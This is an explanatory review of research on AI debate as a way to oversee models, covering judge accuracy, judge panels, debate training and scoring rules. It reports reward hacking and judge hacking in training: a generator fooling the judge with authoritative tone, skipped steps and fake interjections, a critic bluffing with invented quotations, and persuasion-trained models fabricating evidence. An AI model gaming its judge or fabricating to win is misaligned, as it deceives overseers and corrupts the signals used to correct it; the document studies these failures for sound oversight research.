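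The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the result isn't reliably better than guessing, with a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 67 per cent. The comparison between the two groups is even less certain, and one could be as much as 13 to 15 points better than the other. A debate could also help in a simpler way, because the questions within a topic all depend on the same general fact. Anyone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed can work out several answers at once. A debate about one step of a long proof wouldn't necessarily help with the next step.

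### AI judges without an assigned belief

The five commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues tried as judges were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time before reading anything.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
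| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (*p* = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not (*p* = 0.068), but its fall after a consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, was larger and significant.

The paper concludes that debate doesn't reliably help weaker AI judges, which is right for total accuracy. The individual changes of answer are a little more encouraging, because all five models were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 10 per cent of its right ones, but its accuracy fell because it started with nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones. At the same rates, debate would have raised its accuracy on any set of questions where it started below 63 per cent. However, the correction rates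 are based on small numbers of wrong answers, and nobody has checked whether the rates would stay the same on harder questions.

Three small models with downloadable weights did worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74 to 63 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B's from 68 to 59 and Gemma-3-4B's from 72 to 48, though only Gemma's fall was significant. Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first in each round and 27 per cent when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83 and 42 per cent. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so a judge that always believed the side shown first would be right exactly half the time. The models again drifted towards chance, but this time their accuracy fell because they had started above 50 per cent.

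### AI judges with an assigned belief

To study how AI judges give up mistakes, researchers need judges that make them. Both research groups therefore wrote beliefs into the models' instructions.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, background, politics and COVID-19 opinions of each human participant. After debates, these imitation judges were right 77.3 per cent of the time, or 78.5 per cent when the debaters knew whom they were addressing. The human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without these details 69.8 per cent. The researchers suggest such judges could help supervise advanced models.

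The gain from adding a persona doesn't seem to come from imitating people well. In debates, the persona judges agreed with the humans they were modelled on 66 per cent of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o was also judging copies of itself, so the result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model.

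Carro and colleagues told their AI judges to hold either the right or the wrong general belief on each topic. Judges given the wrong belief usually started with the wrong specific answer too. The effect of the debate then depended on the model.

| Judge | Given the right belief, before and after | Given the wrong belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, then 99.5% | 16.7%, then 5.6% |
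| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, then 93.4% | 13.1%, then 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, then 100% | 6.1%, then 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, then 94.9% | 17.7%, then 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, then 100% | 3.5%, then 20.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever they had been told to believe. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy rose by only one point because a gain of 13 points in one half of its judgments was mostly offset by a loss of 11 in the other. Averaging over judges with opposite beliefs can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

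A debate gives a judge arguments for both sides, so a judge who wants to keep a belief can always find support for it. A consultancy gives arguments for only one side. After consultancies, Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the opposite direction, from 92 to 75 per cent when it began with the right belief and from 11 to 21 per cent when it began with the wrong one. It tended to follow the consultant, who was right half the time, so both figures moved towards 50 per cent.

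It is unclear how much of this is a change of belief. Each model judge was instructed to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, ignore its general knowledge, and revise its belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have been convinced by the false side or may have been following instructions. Humans with the wrong belief had no such instructions, which is one reason the contrast between people and models may reflect more than a difference in judgment.

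The AI judges' confidence did not help identify these mistakes. They were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, so judges given the wrong belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Gemma's confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition, even where its accuracy fell sharply. Acting only on confident verdicts worked for people, but it would have selected the wrong answers from these models.

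### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues put human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, and took the majority's answer as the group's. The groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028).

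The researchers formed these groups on paper afterwards from people in the three debate groups, so the result is a reanalysis of the same judges, not new evidence that debate works. The 216 judges gained about 13 points individually. Majority voting accounts for the other six or so points of the 19-point rise, because it magnifies a lean in either direction. If three people are each right 59 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right about 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed result. Voting therefore added only about four points compared with a single judge after the debate.

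Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. One group of judges then discussed the question in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another group discussed the question with two AI judges, one given the right belief and one the wrong belief. That group's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

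The AI panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, split as evenly as possible so that one side had a majority of one. The accuracy of three-judge panels stayed at about 50 per cent after three rounds of discussion. Requiring these panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (*p* = 0.022). Nearly all of the loss came from panels where most judges had been assigned the right belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

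The scoring may have exaggerated that loss, because it counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels (4.1 per cent) failed to agree, and the overall fall was 19 panels, so deadlock could explain a good part of it. A deadlocked panel is less dangerous than one that agrees on a wrong answer, because a supervisor can see that the question is unresolved.

### Why the right minority gave way

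In three-judge panels of identical models, 25 per cent of minority judges switched during an ordinary discussion, compared with 8 per cent of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54 per cent of minority judges switched. In panels of identical models, minority judges with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
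|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The right minority judges were more confident than the wrong ones (81.5 against 78.7) and faced less confident majorities, so lack of confidence doesn't explain why they switched more often. Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. False positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Or the models may have held wrong beliefs more firmly, even though the researchers had instructed both kinds of judge in the same way. The data can't separate these explanations. In the uniform panels, the pressure to conform is well established, but the difference between right and wrong minorities was small enough to be due to chance.

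Research on AI models that discuss a question among themselves helps explain why identical judges gain so little from discussion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models a group of similar agents who update their beliefs after seeing one another's answers. Each agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any round, but its expected value stays the same. Discussion therefore doesn't improve accuracy on average, and nearly all the gain comes from the majority vote. In practice, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that discussion could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

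*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the same mathematical model and identifies two things that can help agents reach the right answer. First, diverse agents are more likely to include one that starts with the right answer. Second, belief in the right answer tends to rise from round to round if agents are more confident when they are right and the others give more weight to confident answers. The uniform panels had neither advantage, since their confidence followed the belief they were assigned.

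In the diverse panels, Carro and colleagues mixed five models and gave them different demographic personas. The accuracy of seven-judge diverse panels rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during discussion (*p* = 0.006), while that of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The reversal in which minority gave way was also statistically significant with seven judges. With three judges, both effects went in the same direction but were not significant. Adding more judges made no reliable difference in either kind of panel.

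Diversity of opinion may not be why the mixed panels did better. The wrong belief took hold less firmly in them, so more of their judges still partly believed the right answer and needed little persuasion to return to it. Some of the added models, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also better than Claude Sonnet 4 at dropping a wrong belief after a debate, and better judges would improve a panel even if variety had no value in itself. Separating these explanations would take mixed panels of models that are equally good alone, and a test of simple voting among them, which the researchers didn't run.

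## What happens when AI models are trained to win the judge's verdict?

In most of the experiments described so far, the verdict had no effect on the debaters. Training turns each verdict into a reward, so whatever persuaded the judge becomes more common in later debates. If the judge regularly makes a particular mistake, the model can learn to cause it. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning approval through the judge's errors instead of through correct answers.

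### How training magnifies an error

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is then correct 86 per cent of the time. Now suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of solutions that contain a certain phrase, whether they are right or wrong. If one solution in a hundred contains the phrase, the judge's overall accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. A test using models that haven't been trained to win the judge's verdict would probably miss so small a drop.

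But a solution with the phrase receives an average reward of 0.95, and one without it receives 0.62, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every solution contains it, the judge is correct only 59 per cent of the time. Correct solutions then receive no more reward than wrong ones, so training no longer favours correct answers.

Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. The manipulative styles in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* moved human verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Lechner and colleagues showed that, in theory, a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in what the debaters learn.

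Models don't always learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning from human feedback had taught models to mislead human evaluators. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts, re-examined one of their settings, which used reading-comprehension questions. With a newer model and some minor fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, but the model learned little that was useful. With two bugs also fixed, training appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate.

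### The first trained debaters to help a judge

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a successful attempt in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of a small model, Llama3-8B, and argued over questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts, partly because the original version agreed with a consultant arguing alone 72 per cent of the time.

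At each of its turns, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from both and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that did better, and to prefer it more strongly when the difference was larger. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the judge's average final confidence after each speech, the target probability of preferring the first was

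1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If the speeches led to confidence of 70 and 60 per cent, the target was 67 per cent. If they led to 90 and 60, it was 89 per cent.

The model won 31 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67 per cent afterwards. The judge also became four percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the same model, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for that. Consultants trained in the same way persuaded the judge 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate.

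After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches repeated the first. Versions of the model that did well as debaters with the original judge also did well with a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained with.

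The comparison with double consultancy showed that most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Even judging the two cases separately and averaging the results closed nearly half that gap. One-round debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, were as useful as two-round debates.

The experiment left out an important part of the original proposal because the researchers assigned each debater an answer. The model could therefore learn to argue better but not to choose better answers, which are mainly what a developer wants from training a model by debate.

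### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, let the model choose. The study trained the model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward.

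A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles in the debate. As the generator, Alice, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, Bob, it then argued about whether the solution was correct. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

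The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob got the rest. If six of the eight favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the model. In one, the judge assessed Alice's solution with no critic. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the known right answer, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the two methods that used a judge, the researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. They wanted to imitate tasks where nobody has such answers, because a developer who had them would train on them.

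In a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They consider the debate to be working even if Bob lies, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers, because after training, as in the original proposal, users see only the first answer.

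### How to detect judge hacking

A rising reward could mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. As in the F1 formula, *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. If *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, then

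MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

In the following invented example, Alice always gets 70 of 100 problems right, but the judge's verdicts change:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
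|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 35 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The MCC falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, so it can reveal hacking by either player. The second row would look like progress if we looked only at Alice's reward.

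A fall in the MCC may indicate hacking, but the MCC can also fall when Alice improves, because her remaining mistakes may be harder to spot and because the MCC depends somewhat on how many solutions are right. The evidence of hacking is much stronger if the reward rises while Alice's accuracy falls, since better solutions can't explain that.

### What debate changed

Without a critic, Alice's accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined, while her reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. She learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add remarks that seemed to come from someone else in the debate. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions included such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

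With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training instead of declining. Her peak accuracy on problems that the researchers had kept out of training was also slightly higher:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Training with debate reached 74.7, recovering about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone (72.6) and training on right answers (77.3).

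The 45 per cent figure is imprecise because the gain was only about two percentage points and the upper limit came from a single training run. There were three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers calculated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

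Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer without the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems and partly because the researchers had to make smaller updates to keep training stable.

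The study also explains why hacking can spread so quickly. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than gains from training on right answers did. They suggest that the same trick may fool a judge on almost any problem, whereas each problem requires different mathematics. Learning to hack on a few problems could therefore change how the model behaves on many others.

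Other attempts to prevent hacking failed. Asking the judge which of two solutions was better sped up hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered accuracy and made it decline more steeply. In preliminary runs, debating a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic.

### Instructions and rewards

The usual instructions told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming Alice's solution if he found nothing materially wrong with it. He often confirmed it early in training but rarely did later, because he received more reward when the judge rejected it. He learned the same behaviour when the instructions told him to make the strongest possible case against her.

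In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training rewarded right answers more, and her accuracy rose to a similar peak. Training therefore overrode a bad instruction to Alice, as it had a good one to Bob. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to be deceptive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

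### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers expected debate to matter more when the judge couldn't solve the problems alone, so they stopped the judge from reasoning before giving a verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

Without a critic, Alice hacked the weaker judge faster than she had hacked the stronger one. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting Alice reply to the critic slowed it further. With both a critic and a rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the stronger judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance was already stable.

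Longer debates did better here than in the experiments with models that weren't trained to win debates, where extra rounds usually added little. The result also suggests that a developer could make up for some weakness in the judge by changing the debate's rules.

The transcripts are less encouraging. With the weaker judge, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals became more emphatic and accusatory. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, so the extra turn seems to have helped, even though neither player used it as the researchers had hoped.

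### The word limit

All of the successful debates had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty for exceeding it. Bob could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only his critique.

In preliminary runs without the limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so she cannot learn from it.

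Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can tailor his objection to it, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some value in this advantage because it forces Alice to give a very convincing solution. But the advantage is useful only if Bob wins more often when Alice is wrong than when she is right.

The researchers think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Debate reduced hacking by Alice only after the researchers had found a way to stop Bob from hacking. They had to balance the game between the two players, and they could check the balance because they knew the right answers. A developer working on a task without known answers would have to choose the restrictions some other way.

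The limit also applies to honest criticism. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge who understands the subject less well than the critic. If Bob finds such an error but can't explain it, the judge may accept the wrong solution and training will reinforce it. A longer limit gives him more room to explain, but also more room to manipulate. With 150 words, he was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

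Even a critic model that can identify the right verdict may struggle to persuade the judge. The researchers trained the critic, Bob, separately on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded only for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

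Bob's bluffing may cause another problem, because the same model plays both roles and rewarding Bob for false claims also changes Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want debate mainly because rewarding bad behaviour in training could make a model misbehave more generally. The study didn't establish whether rewarding Bob's bluffs has this effect. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

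### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar design but more mixed results. Their generator also became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In the longer debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

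Alice can improve while her judge gets worse, because her training depends on the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts only 20 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The judge wrongly rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. In the earlier example of the persuasive phrase, the judge accepted 95 per cent of both, so Alice's training did not favour right solutions.

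An overly harsh judge can therefore still be useful for training, provided it is harsher on wrong solutions than on correct ones. This benefit disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything. Long before that, the verdicts themselves would be too inaccurate for a supervisor to rely on.

The two studies differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
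|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard; the model began by solving nearly two-thirds | Easier; the model could already solve most |
| Private reasoning | No fixed limit | Up to 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or generator where there was a rebuttal | Critic |

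Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues had to limit the model's reasoning because the problems were so easy that it would otherwise have had little left to learn. Easy problems may also encourage bluffing, because if nine solutions in ten are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections will usually have to attack a correct one.

Wells and colleagues blamed the hacking mainly on the critic having the last word and no incentive to be honest. Both were also true in the main DeepMind debates, where the judge remained reliable for longer. The length of critiques seems at least as important, since the preliminary DeepMind runs without a word limit went wrong in much the same way as the Wells study. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time across the two designs, so the explanation remains uncertain. Wells and colleagues also reported their main comparison from a single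 random seed, so a repeat could come out differently.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and many settings can affect the result. Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead used best-of-*N* selection, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes many arguments, the judge scores them, and the researchers see what would happen if each player used only its highest-scoring ones.

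For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 a question. If the judge's scores rank the *N* solutions from worst (1) to best (*N*), and a player draws *n* at random with replacement and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *k* is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

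With one random draw from 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2 per cent chance of being selected. With ten draws, its chance rises to 18 per cent, and the chance of selecting one of the top five is 65 per cent. The researchers ranked critiques by how low the judge scored the solution, because the critic's goal is to lower that score. They could then select more strongly for one player without changing the other, which is difficult when one model learns both roles.

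The experiments used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. With no critic, stronger selection on programming questions raised the judge's scores but lowered the solutions' accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where the solver gained more from extra time to think than from a debate.

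Selecting the best critiques added almost nothing to the effect of having a critic. In a follow-up analysis posted beneath the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques usually helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

The results on individual programming questions suggest why. On five of the ten, better critiques did help, mainly because they contained a worked counterexample that the weaker ones lacked. On another question, no critique contained one, and selecting the most persuasive critiques made the results worse. Selecting for persuasive critiques also tends to select for correct ones when the critic can show a mistake that the judge can check.

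These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind finding that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. One possible reason is that selection puts much less pressure on a critic than training does. During a long training run, Alice can discover what a fixed critic always misses and exploit that weakness on every problem. Best-of-*N* treats each question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't carry over to the next. But the DeepMind runs with a fixed critic were only preliminary, and Gould and colleagues couldn't rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Their debaters also had no private reasoning, so the critics sometimes raised false objections before finding a real one.

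### Beyond mathematics

All of these recent experiments used tasks with answers that a person or program can check. Debate is most needed for tasks such as open-ended research or summarising a long record of an AI agent's actions, where an answer may be partly right or depend on what people value. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder on such tasks to tell sound reasoning from a plausible or flattering argument. For example, a critic can prove that a plan contains an arithmetic mistake, but may only be able to argue that its research priorities are wrong.

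Testing debate on mathematics problems could also understate what it can do. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Her answer might still be correct even if Bob exposed a faulty step, so the judge might have to solve the problem to be sure. The critic's job would be easier on a task where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

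The judge and the debaters were also similar models, whereas a person supervising a far more capable AI may have quite different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make their experiment closer to real use. People would then design the rules and audit the results instead of judging every debate.

For tasks without right answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models, then checking whether the results have improved with a more powerful judge that was not used in training. This could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not tricks that fool both.

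## How should a debate be scored when the aim is oversight?

In the DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Alice according to the judge's votes but measured the accuracy of those votes with the Matthews correlation coefficient. They needed separate measures because they wanted to train the debaters without using the correct answers, and measuring a judge's accuracy requires those answers.

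Organizers of a public debate series need a score to announce a winner, and they can count votes in whichever way fits their idea of winning. A developer choosing a reward needs to know what it will teach the model to do, and a researcher comparing oversight methods needs a score that rises when judges get closer to the truth.

### Rewarding the shift or the final belief

Suppose a judge gives Alice's answer a 30 per cent chance of being right before anyone speaks. One argument would raise that to 50 per cent and another to 70. If Alice's reward is the judge's final belief, she gets 0.5 for the first argument and 0.7 for the second. If her reward is the change in the judge's belief, she gets 0.2 and 0.4. She gets 0.2 more for the second argument either way, so both rewards favour it equally in training.

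In general, let *b*₀ be the judge's starting belief in Alice's answer and *b*₁ the final belief. Her average reward for the shift is

E[*b*₁ − *b*₀] = E[*b*₁] − *b*₀.

Rewarding Alice for the shift in support teaches her the same thing as rewarding her for her final support. Nothing she says can change *b*₀, the support she had at the start, so the same strategy earns the most under both rewards. Rewarding the shift looks fairer because it gives her no credit for that initial support.

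Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade a simulated person and rewarded the change in that person's belief after every turn. They didn't want to reward the model for openness the person already had. But the changes add up to the final belief minus the starting belief, and the starting belief cancels when training compares several attempts at the same scenario. Rewarding each turn helps because the model learns which turns worked. The model trained this way won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of test conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version rewarded only for the outcome.

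Neither a reward for the judge's final belief nor a reward for the shift in that belief depends on whether the persuader is telling the truth. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, they were rewarded for how much they raised the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a sceptical juror who started at 10 per cent, training raised the smaller model's average shift from 49 points to 86, out of a possible 90, and its fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. Rewarding the final belief would have given the model the same incentive to fabricate.

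These trials had no defence counsel, and an opponent might have made fabrication less effective. Wei and colleagues could count the fabrications because each case came with a fixed list of evidence. They got the best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable strategies, some training on clean examples and a penalty for misconduct.

### When the two rewards differ

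The judge's starting belief in Alice's answer is no longer a constant if she can choose which answer to defend. Suppose the judge begins at 80 per cent for answer A and 20 for answer B, and the debate would end at 60 and 40 regardless of who defends which answer. If Alice is rewarded for the judge's final belief in her answer, she gets 0.6 for defending A and 0.4 for defending B, so she should choose A. If she is rewarded for the shift in that belief, she gets −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, so she should choose B.

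Scoring by judges' final beliefs therefore favours the truth when judges end up on the right side, while scoring by the shift in their beliefs favours it when they move in the right direction. Experiments with human judges don't settle which is more common. In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, people's final answers were right more often than the answers they switched to. In the three debate groups of Carro and colleagues, whose judges started near chance, the answers judges switched to were right more often than their final answers.

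Rewarding the final belief also encourages debaters to tell judges what they want to hear. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated questions with no known answer. They preferred to defend the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured beforehand.

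The rewards also differ if the winner is whoever gains any of the judge's confidence. If a judge's confidence in Alice's answer falls from 90 to 85 per cent, Alice loses, although the judge still thinks she is very likely right. This rule also changes how debaters treat risk. An argument that is certain to add one point always wins, while one that is equally likely to add 30 points or lose 5 wins only half the time, even though it adds 12.5 points on average.

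Shifts are also hard to compare across questions, because a debater whose answer starts at 90 per cent can gain at most 10 points. *ToMAP* (2025), another method for training persuaders, rescales the change in attitude because agreement that is already high is harder to raise. A simple way to rescale would be to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, so that going from 20 to 60 per cent counts the same as going from 80 to 90. Rescaling makes persuaders easier to compare but doesn't show who was right.

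Rewarding changes in either direction is riskier. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes an alternative to debate in which one model predicts what a judge will eventually believe and a second is rewarded for moving that prediction. If one fact raises the judge's belief by 20 points and another lowers it by 20, the second model earns nothing by presenting them together but 40 points by presenting them separately. A model that plans ahead would therefore release information in small pieces. Hubinger suggests training the second model to optimize only its reward for the current step, but developers would then have to verify that it does.

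### Scoring a judge's beliefs

When researchers know the correct answer, they can score the probability that a judge gives to it. A scoring rule is proper if judges expect their best average score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's attempt in 1950 to find a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest.

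Giving judges points equal to the probability they report for the correct answer fails this test, because it rewards exaggeration. A judge who is 60 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average by reporting 60 per cent, but 0.60 by reporting 100 per cent.

The logarithmic score is ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. Higher is better, as in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A judge who believes a claim with probability *q* and reports *r* expects to score

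*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*).

The slope of this expression is *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *q*, so reporting the probability one actually believes gives the highest expected score.

Now suppose a debate raises a judge's belief in a claim from 20 to 60 per cent:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the claim | +40 points | +40 points |
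| Log score before | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| Log score after | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Change in log score | ln 3 = +1.10 | −ln 2 = −0.69 |

Two debates that each move a judge from 20 to 60 per cent confidence in a claim are equally successful when measured by vote shift, even if the claim is true in one and false in the other. The judge's log score rises in the first case and falls in the second. The rise is larger than the fall because a judge who gave a true claim only 20 per cent started further from the right answer. If debates always produced this shift, whether or not the claim was true, they would improve judges' average score only if more than 39 per cent of the claims were true.

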